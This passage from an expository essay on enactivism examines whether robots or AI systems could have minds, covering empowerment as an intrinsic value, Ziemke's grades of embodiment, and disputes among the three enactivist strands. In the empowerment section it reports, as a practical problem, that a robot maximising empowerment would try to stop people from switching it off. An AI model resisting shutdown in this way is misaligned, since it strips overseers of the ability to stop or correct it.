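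Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven followed this in 2022 with an experiment on neural networks that classify images. Recognising an image could raise or lower the network's own learning rate, so its mistakes affected its ability to learn. When the experimenters kept changing which labels went with which images, these vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. This improves on Parisi's hunger input, because a badly regulated network actually loses some of its abilities. But the experimenters decided which images would help or harm the network, and a network with a learning rate of zero remains intact.

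*Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes homeostasis, which corrects an error once it has arisen, from allostasis, which prepares for a need in advance. A robot with homeostasis might look for its charger when its battery falls to 20%, while one with allostasis might top up at 60% because it is about to cross a large field. The paper also separates behavioural autonomy, which is how independently a system copes with its surroundings, from constitutive autonomy, which is how far it contributes to its own construction. Charging early gives the robot more behavioural autonomy but no more constitutive autonomy. Vernon and colleagues regard how far machines could replicate the way organisms regulate themselves as an open challenge.

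The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) applies the same two principles to design AI whose behaviour is governed by "internally maintained and dynamically updated state variables", much as an animal responds to the state of its body. Whether that would satisfy an autopoietic enactivist depends on what the variables measure. If a variable tracks the wear on a joint that the robot can repair, the robot has something to maintain. If it is only a number in memory, it would be a more elaborate version of Parisi's hunger input.

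Other engineers have worked on the body itself. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues described what they called robot metabolism, in which robots made of simple linking bars could grow by taking in bars from their surroundings or from other robots, and could shed broken ones. This turnover of parts is closer to Jonas's idea of metabolism than recharging a battery is. Still, the robots can't make new bars, and the bars don't need to be part of a robot to stay intact.

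### Whether empowerment could be a robot's own value

Christian Guckelsberger and Christoph Salge looked for a value that an engineer could give to any robot without telling it what to seek. Their candidate was empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much a robot could affect what it will sense next:

empowerment in state s = max over p(A) of I(S′; A)

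Here A is the robot's action and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I(S′; A) is the mutual information between them, the number of bits the sensor reading provides about which action the robot took. It equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), the uncertainty about the reading before we know the action minus the uncertainty that remains once we do. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(A) on the robot's actions. The robot doesn't have to follow the distribution that gives the maximum, because empowerment concerns what it could do.

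Suppose a robot on a grid can try to move north, south, east or west, and can sense which square it is on. If all four adjacent squares are free, each action leads to a different square. The action fully determines the result, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. When a wall blocks a move, the robot stays where it is.

| Situation | What the robot can bring about and detect | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
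| Open floor | Four different squares | 2 bits |
| Corner, two moves blocked | Two squares, or staying put | 1.58 bits |
| Dead end, three moves blocked | One square, or staying put | 1 bit |
| Open floor, but each move fails half the time | Four squares, but only half the time | 1 bit |
| Open floor, but the sensor is broken | No detectable difference | 0 bits |
| Switched off | Nothing | 0 bits |

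In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge give several reasons for regarding empowerment as intrinsic. A robot can calculate it from how its own actions affect its own sensors. It contains no specific goal, such as reaching a lamp, and it still applies if someone changes the robot's body. It also falls to zero when the robot can no longer do anything to recover. A robot that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to continue doing so, which they compare to how an autopoietic system maintains its own organisation.

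Guckelsberger and Salge even suggest that a system could make sense of its surroundings without Di Paolo's adaptivity. An agent crossing a narrow bridge in a high wind, for example, has no intermediate states between safe and lost, so it can't notice itself getting weaker. It can still treat the edge as worse than the middle, because from the edge it is more likely to end up where it can do nothing. This requires some grasp of what its actions would lead to, which may make enactivists who reject internal models uneasy. Guckelsberger and Salge reply that this grasp amounts to an understanding of sensorimotor contingencies, and that a neural network might learn to act as if it were maximising empowerment without an explicit model.

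They admit, however, that maximising empowerment does not give an agent a precarious existence. A switched-off robot will eventually decay if nobody turns it on again, as they argue, but an ordinary robot also ages while running, so its activity doesn't hold it together. They also concede that they have not shown that such an agent would produce and maintain its own boundary.

Whether maximising empowerment helps a robot survive also depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose its charger is in a dead end and its battery will last ten more steps. If the robot considers only its next step, it will choose the open floor, where its empowerment is 2 bits, over the charger, where it is 1 bit, and its battery will run out. If it looks more than ten steps ahead, it can predict that staying in the open will reduce its empowerment to zero. In a simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximised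 empowerment did survive when energy was scarce. But someone has to choose how far ahead an agent looks, and its survival can depend on that choice.

The main objection to this value is that having options is different from continuing to exist. A hibernating hedgehog survives the winter by giving up nearly all its options for months. Empowerment could serve an agent's own interests if the agent already had something to maintain, and Guckelsberger and Salge claim little more than this when they say that it must be "grounded in a precarious existence". They also point out a practical problem, that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

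### Five grades of embodiment

Many of these researchers would say that a mind needs a body, but they mean different kinds of body. In *Are Robots Embodied?*, Ziemke distinguished five notions of embodiment.

The broadest sense of embodiment is structural coupling, in which a system and its environment can each change the other's state. Ziemke repeats the example of a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, which is embodied in this sense because the wind acts on the rock and the rock diverts the wind. Software can also be embodied in this way. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, turned people's typed remarks into questions, which affected what they typed next.

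A system has historical embodiment if its past interactions with an environment have shaped it. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, would qualify if a board game counts as an environment. Physical embodiment requires a material body and, on a stricter definition, sensors and motors. Brooks's robot Herbert had all three.

Organism-like embodiment requires a body that resembles a living one in form or in how it senses and moves. The resemblance can be slight. Henrik Lund, Barbara Webb and John Hallam gave a small wheeled robot two microphones, set as far apart as a cricket's ears. The spacing itself helped the robot respond to certain sound frequencies, so it needed less internal processing. Humanoid robots resemble organisms much more closely. In February 2025 the American company Figure introduced Helix, a learned model that turns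 camera images and plain-language instructions into movements of a humanoid's upper body, including individual fingers.

Organismic embodiment belongs only to living, autopoietic systems such as the bacterium *E. coli*. Ziemke explains the difference with a contrast from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. A watchmaker makes the parts of a watch and then joins them, whereas a newt grows its parts from a single cell. Even robots with evolved bodies do not meet this standard. Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved body plans in a computer, but the robots still had to be assembled from parts and did not grow afterwards.

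The five notions cannot be ranked in a single order, because a system can have a history without a body, as AlphaZero does, or a body without having learned anything, as a rock does. Organismic embodiment is a special case of both historical and organism-like embodiment. Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely. A humanoid that runs Helix has an organism-like body and at least a borrowed history, but it is no closer to growing or repairing that body than a humanoid programmed by hand.

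In the table, "stated" means that someone in the strand has given the verdict for that grade or for a system of the same kind. "Inferred" means that the verdict follows, more or less securely, from what the strand's proponents say about other cases.

| Grade and example | Autopoietic enactivism | Sensorimotor enactivism | Radical enactivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling: ELIZA | Not enough for cognition (stated) | No perception, because it has no body to move (inferred) | No basic mind, because it lacks a suitable history (inferred) |
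| Historical: AlphaZero | Not enough, because people set the standard of success (stated for trained robots) | No perception (inferred); only present abilities count (stated) | Perhaps directed at winning, but doubtful as an agent (inferred) |
| Physical: Herbert | Not enough for cognition (stated) | Senses without conscious perception (inferred from the missile) | Has intelligence and cognition (stated for Brooks-style robots) |
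| Organism-like: humanoid running Helix | No cognition of its own (inferred from earlier robots) | Probably not conscious (inferred); a machine with all a person's skills would be (stated) | Possibly a basic mind, depending on whether its training counts (inferred) |
| Organismic: *E. coli* | Makes sense of its surroundings (stated) | Not conscious merely by being alive (inferred from the living tracker) | Has a basic mind (stated) |

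Radical enactivism's verdict on Herbert is the strangest, because it holds that a basic mind needs a history of selection or learning, and Brooks's team designed Herbert by hand. Hutto and Myin could say that the engineers' adjustments amounted to selection, since the team kept whatever worked. But then many other machines would also meet this requirement, including the oven controller that troubled Coelho Mollo and Millière.

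The sensorimotor verdict on the humanoid is the most likely to change. It is based on the robot's small range of skills, which engineers are working to expand, and on the lack of evidence that the robot knows what else it could be attending to. Better skills would not change the autopoietic verdict.

Ziemke wrote in 2001 that robots built with the technology of the time could not be minds. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (2003), he did not rule out future autopoietic artificial systems, and mentioned self-repairing materials as a possible basis for them. He also added a sixth notion, social embodiment, which concerns the part that postures, gestures and facial expressions play in dealing with others. He left open whether social embodiment needs a living body. He acknowledged that tying cognition to life doesn't explain what is special about the cognition of humans and other complex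 animals.

### Enactive ideas in reinforcement learning

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Banafsheh Rafiee and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, approach the subject from mainstream AI. They recommend that AI researchers take up four ideas: experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy, and embodiment.

Experience here means continual interaction with an environment that is too large and changeable for any model to capture, so an agent has to keep gathering its own data. Traffic lights illustrate the link between action and perception. A program that has watched enough videos can predict that yellow will follow green. If the light breaks, that knowledge doesn't help it stop the traffic or find the fault, whereas an agent that had learned by acting could try something.

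Rafiee and Sutton assess autonomy by asking whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and where its standards come from. Suppose a robot is 5 metres from its charger, with a wall in between, and the way round first takes it 8 metres from the charger. A simple controller that measures distance to the charger would treat the first part of the route as a failure. A reinforcement learner can discover that those steps were good because they led to the charger. Rafiee and Sutton regard this as a significant step towards enactive autonomy. But the reward that makes reaching the charger a success still comes from outside the agent, and they say that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

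Rafiee and Sutton are less generous to language models, which they describe as imitating patterns in human text and relying on others to evaluate the results. But many current models also learn by reinforcement, for example from whether a program they have written runs. By Rafiee and Sutton's argument, such models seem to share some of the merits of reinforcement learning, although the standard of success is still external.

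They do not require an agent to be alive. They report that enactivists often base autonomy on autopoiesis, but they themselves draw on a wider set of ideas and leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. It might concern the condition of its battery or hardware, or the skills it has learned. They also ask whether a software agent with digital tools could count as embodied.

These kinds of self-maintenance lead to different robot designs. A robot rewarded for a full battery has much the same kind of goal as Parisi's hungry robot. A robot that repaired its own joints would maintain the body it acts with, but would not yet produce it. An agent that practised its skills to avoid losing them would come close to Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran's web of habits, provided the skills really did fade without use.

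## Whether the three strands share a common core

Enactivists have no agreed list of beliefs, so Rafiee and Sutton could recommend enactive ideas to AI researchers without insisting that a mind be alive. The division into autopoietic, sensorimotor and radical strands is fairly recent, and many of the people it classifies object to it. If the strands have little in common, enactivism as a whole may have no implications for machines, even if individual strands do.

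### Where the labels came from

According to Netland, Hutto and Myin coined the terms "autopoietic enactivism" and "sensorimotor enactivism" in *Radicalizing Enactivism* to distinguish both from their own version. Ward and colleagues made the threefold division standard in 2017, when they used it to introduce a journal issue. They were cautious about it, writing of "at least three semi-distinct currents" and conceding in a footnote that "autopoietic" was perhaps an imperfect term, though already a common one.

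Netland reports that almost no one called an autopoietic enactivist accepts the name. One reason is that these enactivists explain minds through autonomy, and autopoiesis is only the chemical form of autonomy. A writer's daily routine of coffee and late nights could be autonomous even though, unlike a cell, it makes no membrane. Ward and colleagues point out that the word "autopoiesis" does not appear in *The Embodied Mind*.

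The name also suggests more agreement with Maturana than there is. In *REC*, Hutto (2015) listed Maturana and Varela's early work alongside Di Paolo's and Thompson's under what he called autopoietic-adaptive enactivism. But Maturana and Varela had called living things purposeless, whereas Di Paolo and Thompson think organisms have purposes and that self-production alone does not account for cognition.

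Another objection is about priority. Thompson, Xabier Barandiaran and Giovanna Colombetti, who work in the line that *The Embodied Mind* began, have suggested that it is misleading to call the other two strands "enactive" at all. Barandiaran prefers the name "autonomist enactivism" for his own strand, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses "original enactivism". "Original" has a drawback, because the theory has changed since the 1991 book. That book gave a large role to Buddhist philosophy and meditation, which now matter mainly in Thompson's work, and Di Paolo added adaptivity only in 2005.

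Noë has also used several names for his view: the enactive approach, actionism and, since 2021, sensorimotor knowledge enactivism. The labels for the three strands are more useful for classifying theories than people. Myin, who helped to coin them, had earlier written a sensorimotor account of consciousness with O'Regan, and Hutto's list of sensorimotor enactivists includes him.

### Doing without inner representations

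Hostility to inner representations looks like the obvious common ground. Enactivists of all three strands reject the idea that a perceiver builds a detailed picture of the scene and then consults it. Ward and colleagues describe how Noë compares seeing a scene to reading a newspaper online. The whole issue seems available to the reader, although the computer fetches each article only when the reader clicks on it. Noë thinks the detail of a scene is available to us in a similar way.

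One can accept this and still believe in a good deal of representation, since the computer stores each article it fetches. Noë says perception differs from the newspaper because the perceiver downloads no part of the scene. Others in his strand are less strict about representation. Ward and colleagues note that Maye and Engel used representations of sensorimotor knowledge to control robots, and that Anil Seth has combined the sensorimotor theory with the view that brains predict their input. O'Regan is largely indifferent to how perception is implemented.

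Noë wrote in 2004 that experience has "genuine representational content" when the perceiver uses sensorimotor knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now thinks the real task is to rethink what representation and content could be. Hutto and Myin reject content in basic minds but accept it in people who make claims. Thompson comes closest to a general rejection, writing that autonomous systems "do not operate on the basis of internal representations". The three strands therefore share only the rejection of the detailed inner picture, which some cognitivists also reject.

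A stricter ban on representation would still not exclude machines such as Brooks's Herbert. Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst have proposed that enactivism may also be compatible with computation, since some philosophers now define computation without mentioning representation. On such a definition, a machine can compute by following rules for changing one symbol into another, even if the symbols stand for nothing. Hutto and his colleagues have argued against the proposal, so enactivists do not agree about computation either.

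### Perceiving by acting

Netland distinguishes a broad sense of "enaction" from a narrow one. In the broad sense, which he thinks is more common, calling perception enactive just means that it is active or somehow based on action. He cites a handbook that defines an enacted process as one that partly consists in, or partly depends on, "the ability or disposition to act". All three strands easily meet this definition.

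Many opponents of enactivism also accept that seeing depends on an ability to act. A cognitivist may think that people see better when they can move because movement gives the brain better data for its model. Seeing would then depend on action as building an arch may depend on scaffolding. Piccinini, who defended internal models against Thompson, could accept enaction in this sense.

A more demanding version makes action part of perceiving itself. Thompson contrasts the sensorimotor theory with Gibson's on this point. For Gibson, someone who walks past a fence picks up patterns that are already in the light. Walking reveals the patterns without helping to create them, and being carried past would reveal them too. On the sensorimotor theory, as Thompson reads it, the patterns belong to the loop of moving and sensing. For example, the steady stimulation that marks a straight line exists only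 when the eye moves.

This version excludes Gibson and Piccinini, but the strands disagree about which actions count. Hutto and Myin identify basic cognition with actual interactions spread over time, a claim they call the Embodiment Thesis. O'Regan requires only that the perceiver be attuned to what movement would do. Suppose someone lies still and looks at a crack in the ceiling for two seconds. O'Regan can say that the person sees it because of the eye movements they are ready to make. Hutto and Myin would have to treat those two seconds as part of a longer episode of looking, or point to smaller bodily adjustments.

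Hutto and Myin add a Developmental-Explanatory Thesis, according to which a creature's mental activity is explained by nothing more than its past interactions and present surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their aim as finding a minimal set of enactivist claims that is defensible but not trivial. But the thesis excludes the practical knowledge that Noë insists on, and Thompson would want to add self-maintenance. Degenaar and O'Regan deny that a perceiver needs a past at all. Hutto and Myin recommend the two theses as a common core, but proponents of the other strands have not adopted them.

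### Making a world

The narrow sense of "enaction" comes from *The Embodied Mind*, where cognition is "the enactment of a world and a mind". Netland explains this as a single process in which an agent and its environment define each other. A bacterium's metabolism, for example, both keeps it alive and makes sugar count as food. Someone who uses only the broad sense assumes that a perceiver and a perceivable world already exist, and asks how action connects them.

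A robot that learns the shape of a chair by walking round it might enact its perception in the broad sense, but it would not in the narrow sense, because its engineers had finished it before it met the chair, and walking round the chair does nothing to keep the robot in existence. Netland thinks much of Degenaar and O'Regan's conflict with their opponents comes from the difference between these two senses.

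Of the three strands, only the autopoietic one clearly includes enaction in the narrow sense. Ward and colleagues say that sensorimotor enactivists are usually neutral about whether the qualities we perceive exist independently of our activity, and that radical enactivism involves no commitment either way. Noë, however, has moved closer to the autopoietic view. In a 2021 passage quoted by Thompson, he recalls that he had always resisted the idea that enaction brings forth a world. "We make experience, not the world", he wrote. But he now thinks the difference between his view and Thompson's is "not so great after all". He argues that experience is something we do in the situations we find ourselves in, and that doing it helps to make those situations what they are, because to act in the world is to alter it and "in that sense, to make it".

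Thompson replied in 2025 that Noë's theory had supported the bolder idea all along. If an object, as we perceive it, is a stable pattern in the loop between perceiver and surroundings, what counts as an object depends partly on the perceiver. Thompson says the same about colours, since animals with different kinds of colour vision live in different colour worlds. He extends the argument to space, following the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who suggested that we acquire our sense of space by learning how our sensations change as we move.

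Thompson then separates two meanings of "bringing forth a world", a distinction he takes from Di Paolo. In the ontic sense, creatures and their surroundings physically shape each other. For example, beavers build a dam, which creates a pond, and the pond affects how they and their young live. Biologists call this niche construction. In the ontological sense, a world is a setting in which things show up, some in the foreground and others in the background, with more always left to explore. A world in this second sense would not exist without enaction.

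Noë's remark about altering the world fits the beavers well. It is less clear that he accepts the ontological reading. In 2004 he said that our access to the perceptual world depends on our biology, but that its existence does not. Thompson takes him to mean that the world exists independently of us, while how it appears depends on what we do. Thompson objects that this suggests a world "offstage", with a character of its own apart from how it appears to any living being.

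One could object that the edge of a ruler was straight before anybody looked along it. Thompson can agree that physicists describe the ruler correctly, because by "world" he means the one we live in, not the universe as physics describes it. But then his world is close to what Noë used to call experience, and some of the disagreement is verbal. Thompson still goes further than Noë's concession, because he holds that experience and world cannot be separated, so that even the physicist's ruler is intelligible only from within a lived world.

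Noë and Thompson may also disagree about life. Noë's recent books discuss organised activities such as conversation, in which no single participant directs what happens. Thompson describes these activities as autonomous in Varela's sense and says that making sense of things in precarious conditions is part of bringing forth a world. But Noë does not mention precariousness in his remark about altering situations.

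Di Paolo, whom Thompson quotes, says that worlds come from the material consequences of "meaningful engagements". A driverless bulldozer alters its surroundings, as the beavers do, because it changes the ground it then has to cross. But on Di Paolo's wording, it would bring forth a world only if it had a stake in what it was doing, which autopoietic enactivists deny. Noë accepts that acting alters situations, but that alone does not commit him to this condition.

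The table adds one more candidate for the common core, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, according to which all enactivists look to living systems to understand minds and treat cognition as the activity of organisms. Taken literally, this rules out cognition in robots by definition and would also exclude O'Regan from enactivism.

| Candidate core | Autopoietic | Sensorimotor | Radical | Would it exclude a lifeless robot? |
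|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detailed inner picture | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No representational content | Yes, if content means inner representation | No: Noë keeps content and O'Regan leaves the mechanism open | Only for basic minds | No |
| Perception depends on an ability to act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if it can act |
| Agent and world bring each other forth | Yes | Noë in part, O'Regan no | Not committed | Yes, if this requires autonomy |
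| Cognition is the activity of organisms | Yes, with artificial cells as a possible case | O'Regan no | Living things are the model | Yes, if taken literally |

The claims that all three strands accept do not rule out a mind in a lifeless robot, though claims made by only one or two of the strands might.

### Purifying the strands or separating them

Hutto wants to unite the strands by removing what he thinks is wrong with them. He calls enactivism a broad church and says the question of what kind of enactivism his own view is is "ill posed". He describes radical enactivism as a programme to "cleanse, purify, strengthen and unify" what others have produced. He would keep the sensorimotor strand's account of the perceiver's skill without the encoded laws, and the autopoietic strand's account of the bacterium's adaptive responses without the generated meaning. Lawrence Shapiro complained that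 radical enactivism does little by itself to account for the successes of cognitive science. Hutto replied that this was technically correct but missed the point, because the view never stands alone.

Hutto's programme can unite the three strands only if the other two accept his changes, and Noë and Thompson have each defended what he wants to remove. He also thinks the same changes could make theories of the predictive brain acceptable. If he is right, the theories he brings together would be united more by these changes than by any claims they shared beforehand.

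Degenaar and O'Regan, by contrast, define two kinds of enactivism that nobody can consistently combine. On their definitions, as Netland quotes them, autopoietic enactivists see a "necessary and constitutive relation" between conscious experience and self-production or the capacities associated with it, while sensorimotor enactivists hold that we can understand perceptual consciousness without appealing to anything beyond perceptual interactions and how they show in behaviour. Netland rejects the first definition because his side requires autonomy but not metabolism. The two definitions make it hard to place Noë, who explains perception by skill but gives biology a role too. Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran are even harder to place, because their account of a web of habits is both a sensorimotor theory and a theory of autonomy.

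Ward, who helped to make the three-way classification standard, now thinks that the label "enactivism" distorts the approaches it covers. In *What Is Enactivism?*, published in May 2026, he objects to applying the word to every approach that emphasises recurrent loops of sensing and moving. He argues that this ignores three commitments of *The Embodied Mind*: the continuity of life and mind, the primacy of experience, and the reciprocity between science and self-understanding. Reciprocity might arise in research on attention, for example. A psychologist has to start from some idea of what attending is like, her findings may change how she understands her own attention, and the new understanding may suggest different experiments.

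These commitments set the founders apart from O'Regan, who starts from sensors and muscles and does not require life. But the founders' two-point summary of their approach does not mention life. Ward can answer that the summary has to be read with the rest of the book, and in 2017 he and his colleagues read the second point that way. Yet their clearest illustration was Varela's bacterium, which they admit is not in the book.

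Ward's case is strong as history but weaker as a rule for using the word "enactivism". Chemists kept the word "atom", which means "uncuttable", after physicists found that atoms have parts. Enactivists could likewise keep their shared name if they said which commitments they had dropped.

### A scientific and a utopian enactivism

In a 2023 paper, Russell Meyer and Nick Brancazio propose a division between utopian and scientific enactivists that cuts across the three strands. Utopian enactivists try to work out a defensible picture of mind and nature through which to view cognitive science. Scientific enactivists try to use enactive ideas in research and are free to borrow from non-enactive approaches. Meyer later discussed the paper in the online series *The Future of Enactivism* (2024).

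Di Paolo's light-seeking robot raises two questions, and the first can be settled without any opinion on the second. The first, whether neurons with target firing rates help a robot recover from swapped sensors, is scientific, and an engineer could combine the method with an internal map if that worked better. The second, whether the lamps matter to the robot, belongs to the utopian project.

Ward (2023), in *Utopian and Scientific Enactivism*, agrees that enactivists should be clearer about which project they are pursuing. He writes that the revolution many of them hoped for "has not materialised", and that philosophers of embodied cognition still too often excuse themselves from providing detailed models. But he questions whether the projects should be completely separated. Meyer and Brancazio fault *The Embodied Mind* for treating Brooks as an ally even though his work had cognitivist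 elements and he did not care about most of the book's aims. Ward accepts this but thinks some blurring was useful in 1991, because the book had to ignore details to show that roboticists, ecological psychologists and others were moving in a similar direction.

Ward also thinks the founders' commitment to reciprocity rules out a permanent split. On their view, scientific results gradually change our picture of ourselves, and we use that picture to judge whether the science has helped us understand anything. He therefore recommends at most a "trial separation".

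Even this proposal has critics. Van Es (2023), in *Scientific Enactivism and the Theory-Practice Dialectic*, calls it misguided because it obscures how theory and practice develop through each other. In *The Point is to Change the World*, Sanches de Oliveira (2023) argues that the distinction is useful to outsiders but works badly for those who share enactivism's commitments. *Design for Autonomy* (2025) challenges the divide in practice by applying enactive principles to human-computer interaction. Such work shows that one person can pursue both projects at once, but not that success in one counts as success in the other, since a mistaken philosophy of nature could still inspire a well-designed interface.

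### The science of enaction in 2026

These disputes continued in the journal *Adaptive Behavior*, which published *Prospects for the Science of Enaction*, the introduction to a special issue on the subject, online on 31 July 2026. It presents enactivism as a radical framework "based on the flexible dynamics of living systems", which arose in response to the problems of cognitivism and "aimed to be all-encompassing". This description is much closer to Ward's restricted sense of enactivism than to the umbrella sense. O'Regan never aimed to explain everything about minds, and his theory is not based on living systems.

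*Beyond Control* (2026) raised purposiveness as another candidate for the common core. Some people regard it as central to the enactive approach, while others see purposes as a "pre-scientific crutch" that the mathematics of dynamical systems will eventually replace. Varela moved from rejecting purposes to accepting them, so purposiveness isn't common even to all the work that led to the autopoietic strand.

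Matthew Crippen asked in March whether enactivism is a science at all. He thinks it fares badly by most philosophers' standards but better by those of Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists may protect a hard core of principles as long as doing so leads to new, testable predictions. When the planet Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers defended Newton's mechanics by proposing an unseen planet, and then found Neptune. Crippen argues that enactivists have the hard core but struggle with the predictions. They sometimes ignore anomalies, such as the representations that roboticists added to Brooks's designs, or define their terms to exclude alternatives in advance.

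To apply Lakatos's test, we also need to know which core the scientists are protecting. If robots performed better with internal maps, that would be an anomaly for someone who thinks that intelligent action never needs representations. It would not be an anomaly for someone whose core was the continuity of life and mind, since no result about lifeless robots would bear on what organisms are. The worry about definitions is more serious for this second core, because if cognition is defined as something only self-maintaining systems do, a robot's failure to qualify is not evidence for the definition.

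Crippen doubts that a single, internally consistent theory can explain something as complicated as the mind. If he is right, the lack of a common core is less of a problem, because a researcher could explain change blindness with sensorimotor contingencies and a bacterium's behaviour with adaptivity. But if one theory implies that a particular robot is conscious and another implies that it is not, someone who wants to know whether it is conscious still has to choose between them.

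### What "enactivism" rules out

Whether "enactivism rules out machine minds" therefore depends on what "enactivism" means. If the word covers all three strands, the claim is false, because O'Regan then counts as an enactivist and he thinks a suitably built robot could be conscious. If it covers only the autopoietic strand, Thompson's definition of cognition rules out minds in language models and ordinary robots, but not in an artificial cell that maintains and regulates itself. On radical enactivism, the answer depends on whether training gives a machine the right kind of history and whether the machine is enough of an agent.

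Ward's restricted sense of the word does not settle the matter by itself, because anyone who adopts it still has to add the premise that every mind needs the organisation of a living thing. A scientific enactivist in Meyer and Brancazio's sense can build robots without taking a position on it.

The shared name "enactivism" also makes it easy to cite evidence for one strand in support of another. Suppose a company argues that its household robot cannot suffer because enactivists have shown that minds depend on living bodies, and it cites the experiment in which blind people learned to locate objects through vibrators on their backs. That experiment supports the sensorimotor claim that perception depends on how stimulation changes with movement. The robot's stimulation also changes as it moves, and the experiment doesn't bear on whether a perceiver has to be alive.
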